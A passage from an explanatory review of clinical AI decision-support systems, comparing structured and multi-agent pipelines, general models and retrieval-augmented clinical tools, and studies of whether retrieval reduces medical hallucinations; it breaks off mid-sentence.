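Some important decisions can't be reduced to a fixed rule, and a single paragraph of advice isn't enough for them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, collected 100 such cases, and in 74 of them the guidelines gave no clear recommendation. Their system, MedGPT Clinical Explorer (MCE), produces a "conditional strategy", which lists several possible treatments, the conditions each one requires, and what to do if those conditions aren't met.

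MCE has eleven stages. It starts with prior knowledge of how a team of different specialists would approach the case, then records the known, missing and conflicting facts and the goals of treatment. Next it builds three distinct treatment options and two variations, and links each to evidence for and against its use in this patient. It simulates how each option might turn out, criticises them, and repairs or drops the weak ones. Finally it ranks the remaining options, lists the checks that could change the ranking, and assembles a report.

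One patient in the study was 68 and dependent on oxygen, with scarring lung disease and a suspected return of cancer after surgery. Radiotherapy might control the tumour but could also permanently damage the lungs. MCE ranked cautious local radiotherapy first, with gentler palliative care as the fallback, and tied the choice to unresolved facts, such as whether a biopsy would confirm the cancer's return. If the result supported the plan, local treatment would continue. If it didn't, the patient would switch to palliative care, and if it was unclear, the cautious plan would stay in place pending reassessment. A reviewer can check whether all three branches exist and make sense, which is hard to do with a plain recommendation.

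For the main evaluation, 250 physicians from 98 institutions each wrote strategies for nine cases. They had no help in three of them, material retrieved from MCE's knowledge base in another three, and MCE's full report in the rest. The 40 cases used came with six requirements each, written by a panel of 20 senior specialists. AI judges gave every requirement *i* a mark *rᵢ* of 0, 1 or 2, and the score was the weighted share of the possible marks:

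$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{2\sum_i w_i}$$

The weight *wᵢ* was 3 for most requirements and 2 for those about reassessment. The adjusted averages were 53.4 without help, 61.1 with retrieved material and 66.3 with MCE. Retrieval therefore accounts for more than half of the total gain, and the conditional strategy added another 5.2 points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.9).

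Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the system and had it write the reports again. The score fell by 3.6 points without the simulation, criticism and repair, and by 16.6 without the specialists' prior knowledge, so what the designers put in at the start mattered more than the later checking. They removed stages in groups because stages within a group work on each other's intermediate outputs, so the effect of deleting just one would be hard to interpret. This dependence limits how separate the steps of a complex pipeline can be.

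The explicit structure let reviewers find faults. In 12 of 40 full reports, at least one of three AI judges flagged a conflict, a wrongly connected condition or an omission. The team also changed the facts of some cases to create 48 test scenarios. MCE's output met all the requirements in 13, needed a clinician's review in 23, and had a clear gap in 12. The gaps most often concerned what had to happen before a treatment, the order of steps, or what to do if the treatment failed. But when physicians assessed the same scenarios, each agreed with the AI judges on only about 40% of the individual requirements. Automated checks like these can identify passages worth reading, but they can't establish whether the strategy is sound.

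The score is a crude measure. When the researchers deleted relevant content from 36 texts, the score fell in 20, rose in 15 and stayed the same in one. All the cases had already been used in developing or evaluating the system, several of the authors work for the company behind it, and the physicians treated no real patients in the study. The results support the idea that a structured report helps physicians write more complete plans, but they don't show whether those plans are better for patients.

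### Several agents instead of one

Some pipelines give each role to an "agent", a language model with its own instructions and sometimes its own tools. Designers hope that disagreements between agents will show a clinician where the evidence is open to more than one reading. In *CHORAL*, Koh, Kang and colleagues (2026) built such a system for psychiatrists who want to know how a patient may fare before the next visit. It uses data on sleep, activity, movement and phone use. The system first assesses depression, anxiety, stress and sleep independently, then combines the assessments and reviews the result. It keeps a visible record of the evidence, the disagreements and any revisions.

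The team compared CHORAL with a single agent and with the prediction that a patient's state will stay the same. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each outcome so that common outcomes don't dominate. CHORAL scored 0.673, about the same as the no-change prediction at 0.672 and higher than the single agent at 0.639. However, CHORAL detected 40% of the cases in which a patient went from low to high symptoms, all of which the no-change prediction misses by definition.

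The 22 clinicians in the study rated CHORAL above the single agent for weighing the evidence, seeing other interpretations, finding grounds to challenge a judgement and identifying what needed checking. CHORAL gave no clear benefit for setting priorities or fitting into their work. In earlier interviews, one psychiatrist said that a system showing everything at once would probably go unread during a visit.

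Using more agents also takes more computation and time. In a comparison on multiple-choice guideline questions in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, MedAgents, a system where several agents discuss a case, averaged 20.7 model calls and 152 seconds per question. MedDEx was about as accurate with two calls and 1.1 seconds. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, acknowledges that dividing a diagnosis among roles makes disagreement easier to review, but warns that each agent adds new ways to fail and that the gains are uneven and sometimes vanish after accounting for cost and consistency.

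### Do errors compound?

Every added step is another chance to go wrong. Suppose retrieval and the extraction of patient facts each succeed 90% of the time, and drafting and claim checking 95%. If the steps fail independently, the chance that all four succeed is

$$0.90 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 0.73.$$

More than a quarter of the answers would contain a failure, even though each step fails at most one time in ten. With ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time, all ten would succeed only 60% of the time.

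Errors in the early steps of a pipeline carry over to later ones. Lu and colleagues gave the same coded rules progressively worse inputs. The rules matched the scenario in the clinicians' plans in 67.0% of cases with MedDEx's structured fields and calculated cancer stage, and in 24.7% with a free-text summary and a stage predicted by the model.

But steps rarely fail independently. A long, disorganised record can cause errors in both extraction and drafting, and when failures affect the same patients, more of the other patients get answers with no failed step. The four failure rates add up to 30%, so all the steps succeed at least 70% of the time however the failures overlap, and at most 90% of the time, the success rate of the weakest steps. The 73% success rate calculated by assuming independence is therefore close to the worst case.

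An error in one step also doesn't always change the final answer. In the colonoscopy study, multiplying the accuracies of the four fields gives 91% for one pot and about 81% for an average procedure with 2.15 pots. The recommendations were right 96% of the time, presumably because mistakes such as a wrong location often leave the interval unchanged. In MedDEx, removing the code that calculates the cancer stage lowered staging accuracy by 18.8 percentage points but lowered agreement on the final treatment plans by only 1.3. VerifAI's search found none of the experts' abstracts for 42 of 178 questions. If all of those answers had been wrong and the rest had stayed at 81%, the total would have been 62% instead of 71%. The model may have used other relevant abstracts, drawn on its parametric knowledge or guessed correctly.

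Later steps can also catch earlier errors. When the verification step in *ClinicalAgents* (2026), a system for clinical decisions, finds too little evidence, the system goes back to the patient's record to look for the missing information. If the record doesn't contain it, the system marks the point as unresolved. The colonoscopy code compares the number of polyps the endoscopist reported with the number of specimens in the laboratory, since a polyp that broke apart could otherwise count as several.

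In the four-step example, suppose such checks caught half of the failures in retrieval and extraction, and a second attempt corrected them. The success rate of each of those steps would rise to 95%, and the chance that all four steps succeed would rise to 81%. A check helps only if it can detect the error. In the apixaban case, the claim check could not, because it compared the weight of 71 kg with the same note that contained it.

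A single call to a model can fail in the same ways, because the model still has to pick a weight, find the right paragraph and count the criteria to answer the dosing question. The 73% is therefore an argument for a single call only if the single call does better on the same cases. When a single call gives a wrong answer, the developer has no stored weight or passage list to examine, and the model's own account of its reasoning may or may not fill that gap.

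Passing on only selected facts can improve results. With MedDEx, replacing a free-text summary of the patient with structured fields raised agreement on the treatment plan by an average of 9 points, on a task where the designers knew which facts the guideline needed.

### Cases the designers did not foresee

A pipeline with fixed fields discards any information that has no field. The apixaban rule above has three inputs, so it returns the same dose whether or not the patient takes ketoconazole. It would also return a dose for someone with triple-positive antiphospholipid syndrome, a clotting disorder for which the FDA label does not recommend the drug. Under the label, apixaban should be stopped at least 48 hours before elective surgery with a moderate or high risk of bleeding. If the patient were about to have such surgery, the code would still return 2.5 mg twice daily, and a reviewer who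 checked the age, weight and creatinine would find all three correct.

Designers can add fields for interacting drugs, clotting disorders and planned operations, but each new field needs its own extraction and tests. They can also have the code abstain whenever a case looks unusual. Zecevic and colleagues describe an earlier colonoscopy system that matched fixed text patterns and abstained in this way. It excluded patients with poor bowel preparation, previous bowel surgery, missing polyp sizes and several other complications, so staff had to review many real reports manually.

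Their own system reads more varied reports, but its rules still receive only what the colonoscopy and laboratory reports contain, so they miss important facts elsewhere in the patient's history. They would also miss the planned operation if it appeared only in a surgeon's letter. A model given the whole record in one call would at least receive the letter, though it might still overlook it.

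## The case that the model's own reasoning matters more

A surgeon's letter in the record, a retrieved drug label or a table of extracted facts helps only if the model takes it into account. In most systems, a language model still has to read the material and draw the right conclusion from it. On this view, better general-purpose models improve reliability most, and extra sources or steps address a lesser cause of error.

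The apixaban example fits this argument because the system had already found the right paragraph of the FDA label, so searching more medical literature would not have changed the dose. Its error was to treat a 2023 weight as current. A model that read the whole record, found two weights and compared their dates could have reached 2.5 mg without a step designed for conflicting weights. It could also have found a ketoconazole prescription or a planned operation, each of which the pipeline's designers would have had to anticipate.

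Specialised medical software may also fall behind general models. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi says that general models large and complex enough to take in data from specialist fields often outperform smaller bespoke ones.

### Mistakes made with the facts in view

Kim and colleagues provide the main evidence for this view. According to the abstract of their paper's second version, they tested seven general models, including Gemini-2.5 Pro, and four medical models, including MedGemma, on seven tasks. The median share of responses without a hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. Physicians attributed 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty causal or temporal reasoning. If that share applied everywhere, a search system that supplied every missing fact would remove only about a third of the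 errors.

The first version, from March 2025, uses a benchmark called Med-HALT. Its seven tests are probably the seven tasks of the second version.

| Med-HALT test | What the model has to do | Would looking it up be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| False confidence | Judge whether a suggested answer is correct, and explain why | Sometimes |
| None of the above | Notice that every option offered is wrong | Sometimes |
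| Fake questions | Recognise a nonsensical medical question | Rarely |
| Abstract to link | Give the PubMed address of an abstract | Yes |
| ID to title | Give the title that belongs to a PubMed number | Yes |
| Title to link | Give the PubMed address of a title | Yes |
| Link to title | Give the title found at a PubMed address | Yes |

A correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses a quarter point. Under Kalai and colleagues' formula, guessing is then worthwhile for any model with more than a 20% chance of being right. Even a blind guess among four options has an expected score of 0.0625, so the benchmark gives models little reason to abstain.

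Some of the first version's results suggest that the model's own reasoning matters. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question reduced hallucinations in various models without giving them any new facts. However, this written reasoning can mislead readers about how the model reached its answer. Web search helped strong models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini less, but Gemini 2.0 Thinking performed best with it.

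Seven annotators with medical degrees or equivalent expertise also reviewed five models' answers about 20 published hospital cases. The models received the text of each case and had to put the events in order, interpret the laboratory results and suggest a diagnosis. On the ordering task, GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 24.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.5% and o1 0.25%. All the models had the same text, so access to sources can't explain the difference. Some omissions were serious. In a cancer case, one answer left out a markedly raised lactate level, a sign that tissues may be short of oxygen. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 20 cases and the researchers point out a discrepancy in the data for one Gemini model, but the gap between GPT-4o and the best models is very wide.

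The gap between general and medical models is weaker evidence because it has little bearing on retrieval. The medical models in the first version were PMC-LLaMA, MedAlpaca and AlpaCare, all adapted from versions of Llama, and the last two have just 13 billion parameters. Their poor scores suggest that extra medical training does not make up for a weak starting model, but they don't show how a strong model would do with a medical library attached. A search tool could also answer four of the seven tests almost perfectly, since they require only a PubMed address or title.

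The share of errors that physicians blamed on reasoning also depends on the tasks. A model that is given the whole case and has to put its events in order has more chances to get the timing wrong than to fail for lack of knowledge. If the physicians in the second version reviewed similar tasks, the 64–72% describes errors in reading a case, and the share could be much lower for questions about a rare drug or a guideline that changed last month.

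### General models against clinical products

In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison of general models with tools sold to clinicians. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models did better than the clinical tools on all three sets of questions.

The first set was 500 MedQA questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. TechTarget reports scores of 97.4% for Gemini, 94.2% for GPT, 90.2% for Claude, 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions, which could easily be chance, but Gemini's lead over OpenEvidence was a substantial 39 questions.

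The second set, 500 items from the HealthBench benchmark, measured agreement with expert clinicians, as judged by a panel of three AI models. After peer reviewers objected that general models had probably seen the benchmark answers in training, the researchers added 100 real questions that physicians had asked language models. Twelve clinicians rated the answers to these questions for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which system had written each one. Three clinicians rated each answer, and Google's AI Overview was included as a sixth system for reference, for a total of 1,800 ratings, according to CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study*.

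Ghassemi and Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, took no part in the study. Both told Spichak that the real questions were its most compelling part, but Ghassemi thought the general models' fluent, conversational style would help them in an overall ranking. In Almanac's evaluation, physicians preferred ChatGPT's answers even though they rated Almanac's as more factual, which gives this view some support.

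The companies objected more strongly. UpToDate criticised the small sample and the lack of a rigorous clinical standard to compare the answers with. Outsiders can't reproduce the sample because the researchers released only some of the real questions. OpenEvidence called for a retraction. It said the researchers had asked for access to its software to support a competing product, and the paper appeared after OpenEvidence refused. Oermann stands by the results and says his team disclosed its interests as the journal requires.

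A later preprint found that OpenEvidence outperformed the general models, but according to Spichak, the company helped collect the data and paid the physicians who rated the answers. The *Nature Medicine* study is better evidence, but it compares finished products at one point in time, and the general models' lead on exam questions may partly reflect memorised material.

### A benchmark with the opposite result

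Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, instead examine how often a patient would be at risk of harm if a physician followed the system's advice as written. The 2026 version of their preprint, from the ARISE research network, covers 45 language models and four clinical RAG systems. Its main analysis compares the four RAG systems with 20 recent or otherwise notable models.

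The benchmark has 100 cases based on messages in which primary care physicians at Stanford asked a specialist for advice. The researchers changed details to protect the patients, then made ten variants of each case that differ in ways that shouldn't affect the advice. For every case, three physicians rated possible actions from 1 to 9. A system commits an error of omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or more, and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or less.

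The main score combines precision *P*, the share of recommended actions that the experts considered appropriate, with recall *R*, the share of appropriate actions that the system recommended:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In both shares, each action has a weight of 1, 8 or 24, depending on whether getting it wrong risks mild, moderate or severe harm. Suppose a case calls for one action with a weight of 24, two with 8 and four with 1, for a total of 44. A plan that leaves out the four minor actions has a recall of 40/44, or 91%, while one that leaves out only the most important action has a recall of 20/44, or 45%.

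Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had an error with the potential for severe harm, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The clinical RAG systems had the lowest rates. As a group, they had a higher *F*₁ score than the four leading general models (one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, plus the best openly available model), whether or not a prompt asked for a complete plan. The RAG systems also lost less accuracy on the variants.

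That result contradicts the rival view, and it probably isn't an artefact of the grading. A Gemini model matched each answer to the experts' list, and using it as the grader could have favoured general models. But it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.80 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect).

The selection of products is a bigger concern. Wu and colleagues could run the full benchmark only on systems whose makers provided automated access, so companies that expected to do badly could stay out. The team also typed a subset of cases into clinical products by hand. Every product tested both ways scored lower by hand than through automated access, although the tests took place at different times. A physician using the ordinary website may therefore get somewhat worse advice than the headline result suggests.

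More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Some of these are debatable, because the grader counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it, and many concerned counselling or follow-up. Still, checking an answer's citations will not reveal a test that the answer should have recommended but didn't. Either a search or better reasoning may lead the model to include the missing test, and the benchmark does not show which of them helped the RAG systems.

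The study also tested having one general model review another's answer or combine several answers into one. This extra step didn't always help, and the gains depended on having a strong model do the final review. Teams with models from different companies beat a model reviewing its own work by 2.6 percentage points, presumably because models from different companies share fewer mistakes.

### Why these comparisons cannot settle the matter

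Defenders of retrieval can point out that neither study isolates its effect. OpenEvidence and Gemini differ in their underlying models, instructions, document collections and search methods. A prompt asking for completeness improved the general models' scores and lowered those of the RAG systems, which led Wu and colleagues to suggest that carefully written instructions help the clinical products. A fair test of retrieval has to keep the model fixed and change only whether it receives documents.

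Spichak does not mention whether the three general models in the *Nature Medicine* study could search the web. If they could, the study compared open web search with searches of selected medical sources, and its result is not an argument against retrieval. If they couldn't, the result is more impressive, at least on the real questions, where memorised exam answers don't help.

The two views also conflict less than the product rivalry suggests, because every RAG system contains a language model that its developers can replace with a better one. But a better model won't necessarily protect the system from bad documents. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, even GPT-5.5 gave up most of its correct medical answers after reading outdated evidence.

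A more accurate system also has to influence what physicians do. Wu and colleagues had 101 generalist physicians write plans for six cases each, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI raised their scores, but those who used it still scored below leading models alone, and they often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. OpenEvidence points out that when physicians were free to choose, they used its tool in 22.3% of responses and all other outside chatbots combined in 19.8%. The company says physicians trust it because it cites sources, but the benchmark did not evaluate citations.

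The last reply is that accuracy alone doesn't make an answer checkable. Gemini's 97.4% on MedQA means 13 wrong answers out of 500. If the answers come without sources, a physician who wants to find those 13 has to look up all 500. A better model makes fewer errors, but each remaining one takes as much work to find as before, and the physician has less reason to look.

Rodman told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. He can confirm a dose by checking the label, but there may be no single document that settles a difficult case.

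## Does retrieval reduce false statements?

Studies that asked the same model the same questions with and without documents have found mixed results. False statements became much rarer when the documents came from one guideline that contained the answers, but not when the system had to search millions of articles. In that case, one model's answers got somewhat worse.

### Searching a large medical library

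Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) examined the process from search to answer in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. The lead author, Hyunjae Kim of Yale, is not the Kim whose team ran the Med-HALT tests. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgements about 800 answers and the passages behind them. The answers came from GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small openly available model. Each model answered 200 questions with and without retrieval. Half of the questions were ones patients had asked doctors on an online platform, and the rest were detailed cases in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

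The team surveyed 29 papers on medical RAG and built a typical system. MedCPT, a retrieval model for biomedical text, searched 23.9 million PubMed articles, Wikipedia, textbooks, clinical guidelines and StatPearls, a medical reference work. The language model then received the 16 highest-ranked passages.

Each question came with an expert's answer, divided into the "must-have" statements that a correct answer needs, 1,925 in all. Human annotators had marked these statements for the patients' questions, and GPT-4o picked them out for the exam questions. The experts compared every passage with every must-have statement for its question and called a passage relevant if it fully or partly supported at least one. Three measures describe how well the search did within the first *k* passages.

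| Measure at *k* = 16 | What it counts | Patients' questions | Exam questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the first *k* passages that are relevant | 28% | 15% | 22% |
| Miss rate | Share of questions with no relevant passage among the first *k* | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Coverage | Share of must-have statements that at least one of the first *k* passages supports | 40% | 26% | 33% |

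Precision and coverage can differ a lot for the same question. If four of the 16 passages are relevant but all support the same one of five must-have statements, precision is 25% and coverage is 20%. If four more of the 16 supported that statement, precision would double to 50% and coverage would stay at 20%.

These results are poor, and they would have been worse if the experts had required a passage to establish the whole statement. The experts counted a passage as partial support if it was related to the statement, even when the reader needed outside knowledge to complete the inference. Results were probably worse on the exam questions because their long histories and lists of symptoms gave the search too much to match. Some failures were simpler, such as when a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious between people. The search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison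 Ivy and a 1992 film, and Llama described the character.

The team measured the next stage, selection, by checking which passages each model cited. Of the passages GPT-4o cited, 41% were relevant (selection precision), and it cited 49% of the relevant passages (selection recall). Llama's precision was 43% and its recall was 28%. On average, GPT-4o cited 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant passages per question. A citation is only indirect evidence that a model used a passage, but these figures suggest that neither model was good at telling relevant passages from irrelevant ones.

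Finally, the experts marked each statement in the answers as true or false. With retrieval, the share of answers containing no false statements fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. The share of statements that were true fell by 1.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 1.9 points for Llama. Answers contained about 20 checkable statements on average, so a small increase in false statements can affect many answers.

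GPT-4o's six-point drop amounts to 12 answers out of 200. Each version of the system answered each question only once, and its wording was partly random, so a second run would have given somewhat different numbers. Experts who rated the same statements also agreed only moderately about which were true (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The study is therefore stronger evidence that retrieval failed to help than that it did harm.

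It also shows that retrieval helped when the search found support for a must-have statement and the model cited it. GPT-4o covered 71.7% of these statements with retrieval and 68.2% without it, while Llama's coverage rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. When the search found no support and returned irrelevant passages, Llama, the small model, left out statements it had made without retrieval, and its coverage fell from 51.3% to 44.8%.

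### What filtering and rewriting recovered

Hyunjae Kim and colleagues then tried to improve the search in two ways. In the first, the model answers the question unaided, and the system uses that draft as the search query. The draft may name the likely disease or drug, which makes its wording closer to a medical article's than the patient's question was. On questions from the MedQA benchmark, this raised the share of apparently relevant passages from 13% to 32%.

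The second repair is a filter that removes irrelevant passages before they reach the model. The team trained a copy of Llama to do this on 3,200 passages that the experts had labelled. In tests on passages held back from training, 59% of the passages it kept were relevant. It kept 66% of all the relevant passages, compared with 32% for GPT-4o without such training. The 13% and 32% reported for the MedQA test are based on this filter's classifications, so they include its errors.

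Five multiple-choice benchmarks showed what the repairs were worth. These are Llama's results with 16 passages:

| Benchmark | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Retrieval with both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| MMLU (medical questions) | 73.8% | 76.4% | 78.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (medical questions) | 62.0% | 58.3% | 62.8% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 57.8% | 62.2% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 16.2% | 20.6% |

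The paper's headline gains are higher because they use the best number of passages for each benchmark. The largest is 12 points, on MedMCQA with 32 passages, but ordinary retrieval with 32 passages accounted for 9.2 of those points, so the repairs added less than three. The repairs mattered far more on MedQA, where ordinary retrieval lowered Llama's score at every setting. GPT-4o gained 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA, but nothing on the other three benchmarks, where it already scored between 86% and 93%.

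The experts did not rate any answers from the repaired system. Better searching led the models to choose the right option more often on the benchmarks, but this does not show whether their written answers would have contained fewer false statements.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 both date from 2024, which makes them old by late 2026. A newer model may be better at ignoring irrelevant passages, but it can also answer more questions without retrieval, so it has less to gain. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* compares 25 models, including the somewhat newer GPT-5 and o3, on 104 radiology questions. Each model answered without retrieval, with ordinary web retrieval, and with a method that searches separately for each possible diagnosis and reasons over the results in several steps. The multi-step method consistently improved diagnostic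 accuracy. However, it changes how the model reasons as well as what text it receives, so retrieval may not explain all of the gain, and accuracy in choosing a diagnosis doesn't show whether a written answer is free of false statements.

### One guideline, five models

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, tested retrieval from a much smaller source, the 156-page German guideline on cancer of the mouth. They wrote 50 questions about the guideline and asked five models to answer them with and without access to it.

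The search ran once by keyword and once by vector. To merge the two lists, it gave each passage a score of 1/(60 + *r*) for its rank *r* in each list and added the scores. This favored passages near the top of both lists. A slower model re-ranked the best 20, and the language model received five. The search had a recall of 92%, measured against the sections that the team had marked as holding the answers.

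Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each answer with the guideline's answer and scored its accuracy from 1 to 5. It flagged a hallucination if any claim contradicted the guideline or established knowledge, or contained invented details.

| Model | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Answers with a hallucination, without | Answers with a hallucination, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
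| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 26% | 2% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 36% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 64% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 58% | 6% |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.18 | 4.48 | 28% | 4% |

Overall, the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 42% to 4%. Accuracy gains were large for Mistral, Qwen and GPT-OSS, but not statistically significant for DeepSeek and GPT-5. One explanation is that a five-point scale leaves little room for improvement above 4. Removing one invented detail from a mostly correct answer can also clear the hallucination flag without changing the accuracy score much. Hallucination rates also fell on 25 further questions about the same guideline (from 32% to 1%) and on 20 questions about a guideline on jaw necrosis (from 40% to 4%).

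Three surgeons also rated the answers, after software removed the citations that would have revealed which ones came from the retrieval system. The surgeons still correctly identified whether the model had access to the guideline in 98.5% of 1,498 guesses, so Vollmer and colleagues gave their ratings little weight. The automated judge only partly avoids this problem, because it read the same recognisable text and the team had checked its scores against the surgeons' ratings.

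The known bias of automated judges toward long answers can't explain the result, because retrieval shortened the answers from an average of 484 words to 264. Shorter answers have fewer places for an error, but after adjusting for length, the odds of a flagged hallucination with retrieval were still only 0.06 times the odds without it.

The questions favoured retrieval because the team derived all of them from the guideline. Of the 50 questions, 17 were about details such as the strength of a recommendation or the grade of evidence behind it. Few people would know these without opening the document, and a model that guesses will often invent them. The 42% is therefore a poor estimate of how often these models say false things about medicine in general. It is more relevant to a hospital whose staff want to know what a particular guideline says, and for that use the benefit of retrieval looks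 large.

### Three narrower tests

*Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation* (Wada, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.2 11B, a model small enough to run on a hospital's own computers, on 100 invented cases involving the iodine-based dyes that make blood vessels and organs stand out on a CT scan. Hallucinations appeared in 8% of the model's answers without retrieval and in none when it could draw on a collection of guidance about the dyes. For a three-year-old weighing 15 kg, the model suggested 5 to 10 mL in total without retrieval, but with retrieval it calculated 22.5 to 30 mL from the child's weight.

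Wada and colleagues use "zero hallucinations" to mean that a single radiologist found no clinically dangerous misinformation in any answer. Finding none in 100 answers is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Retrieval corrected the weaker Llama model's mistakes, but three larger commercial models had no hallucinations on these cases without it, and the radiologist ranked all three above Llama with retrieval.

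Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, found no such benefit. Endocarditis is a dangerous heart infection, and patients at high risk take antibiotics before some dental procedures to prevent it. The researchers gave models the American Heart Association's 2021 guideline to search, had them answer 28 true-or-false questions, and compared the results with an earlier study without retrieval. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with and without retrieval, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower with it. When the prompt began by telling the model it was an experienced dentist, retrieval slightly raised GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores but still lowered Claude's.

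None of these differences was statistically significant, and with only 28 questions, each was worth 3.6 percentage points. The two sets of results were also collected at different times, so the models may have changed in between. The scoring counted a refusal or an uncertain reply as wrong, which would penalise a reply that the passages were inconclusive. The study gives reason to doubt that retrieval always helps, but it doesn't establish that retrieval harmed these models' performance.

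In *Re*, a letter to the journal, Mourão and Juliasse (2026) treat the lower scores as a real loss of accuracy, which the statistics don't establish. They also rightly object that an accuracy score gives the same weight to withholding antibiotics from a patient with an artificial heart valve as to prescribing them for someone who doesn't need them. The first mistake can be far more dangerous.

Another study varied only where the system searched. In *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025) asked three versions of Perplexity, a commercial search assistant, 130 neurology questions. Each version answered every question four times with access to the whole web and four times with a "whitelist" that restricted it to the websites of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. Two neurologists rated the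 answers without knowing which version they were reading.

| Perplexity version | Correct, open web | Correct, whitelisted sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |

Both columns of the table involve retrieval, so it can't show whether retrieval beats a model working alone. It does show that a cleaner set of sources improved the answers of all three versions, especially Sonar, the weakest, whose rate of plainly wrong answers fell by about a third. That rate hardly changed in the two stronger versions, where the gain came from partly right answers becoming fully right. As in the German benchmark, the questions came from the organization whose documents the system searched, so these results are a best case for the whitelist.

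### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the systems had to search. Finding the right five passages in one guideline is much easier than finding 16 good ones among millions of articles. The Yale team's passages supported a third of what the answers needed, while the German search reached a recall of 92%. The two measures differ, but the gap is too wide for that difference to explain. When the German researchers skipped the search and gave DeepSeek the correct section for each question, its accuracy rose to 4.96 out of 5 and the judge flagged nothing.

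A small collection doesn't help if it doesn't fit the question. Rewthamrongsris and colleagues cite a study in which content from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook, changed various models' accuracy by between −10.3% and +1.9%. Their own system searched only the relevant guideline but still did poorly. They suspect this is because the guideline puts its most important information in tables, which are hard to split into passages and match to a question.

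How much the model already knows matters too, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly by itself. With retrieval, a share *r* of its wrong answers become right and a share *h* of its right answers become wrong. Accuracy rises only if

$$(1-a)\,r > a\,h.$$

Llama answered 52.8% of the MedMCQA questions correctly without retrieval. If retrieval turned 2% of those correct answers into wrong ones, it would have to correct 2.2% of the wrong answers to break even. GPT-4o answered 92.2% of the MedQA questions correctly, so at the same 2% rate, retrieval would have to correct almost 24% of its errors. That is hard to do when the search finds nothing relevant for many of the questions.

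This could also explain the endocarditis result. The 2021 guideline is well known, and Rewthamrongsris and colleagues think it was probably in large models' training data. But a strong model doesn't know everything. On the 25 extra questions about mouth cancer, GPT-5 gained 0.64 points in accuracy, a statistically significant improvement, and DeepSeek gained as much as Mistral. The benefit depends on whether the model already knows the answer to the particular question, and its general ability is only a rough guide to that.

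The studies also differ in which errors they count. Hyunjae Kim and colleagues failed an answer if it contained any false statement, and more than 60% of Llama's unaided answers failed. Wada and colleagues looked for dangerous misinformation and found it in 8% of the answers from a similar model. The questions were different too, but much of the gap probably comes from what each study counted as an error.

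Even the same team can get very different hallucination rates. In the first round of the German study, surgeons flagged hallucinations in 1.3% of the answers from Mistral without retrieval. In the later round, the judge flagged 36%. The written definitions of hallucination were similar, and both covered claims that contradict the guideline. Also in the first round, a version of GPT-5 with access to the guideline had a rate of 7.3%, higher than Mistral without it. Vollmer and colleagues treat the later figures as replacing the earlier ones, but a drop from 42% to 4% depends on how strictly the evaluator reads the answers.

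A single average for the effect of retrieval would mean little. Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, reviewed 44 studies and did not pool their results because the designs and outcomes varied too much. They report that retrieval reduced hallucinations by 30–50%, but that range covers studies of mixed design and doesn't isolate the effect of giving one model access to documents.

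### Why passages cannot guarantee a true answer

A model with passages in view generates text in the same way as a model without them. For a question *q* and passages *D*′, the probability of an answer made up of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on is

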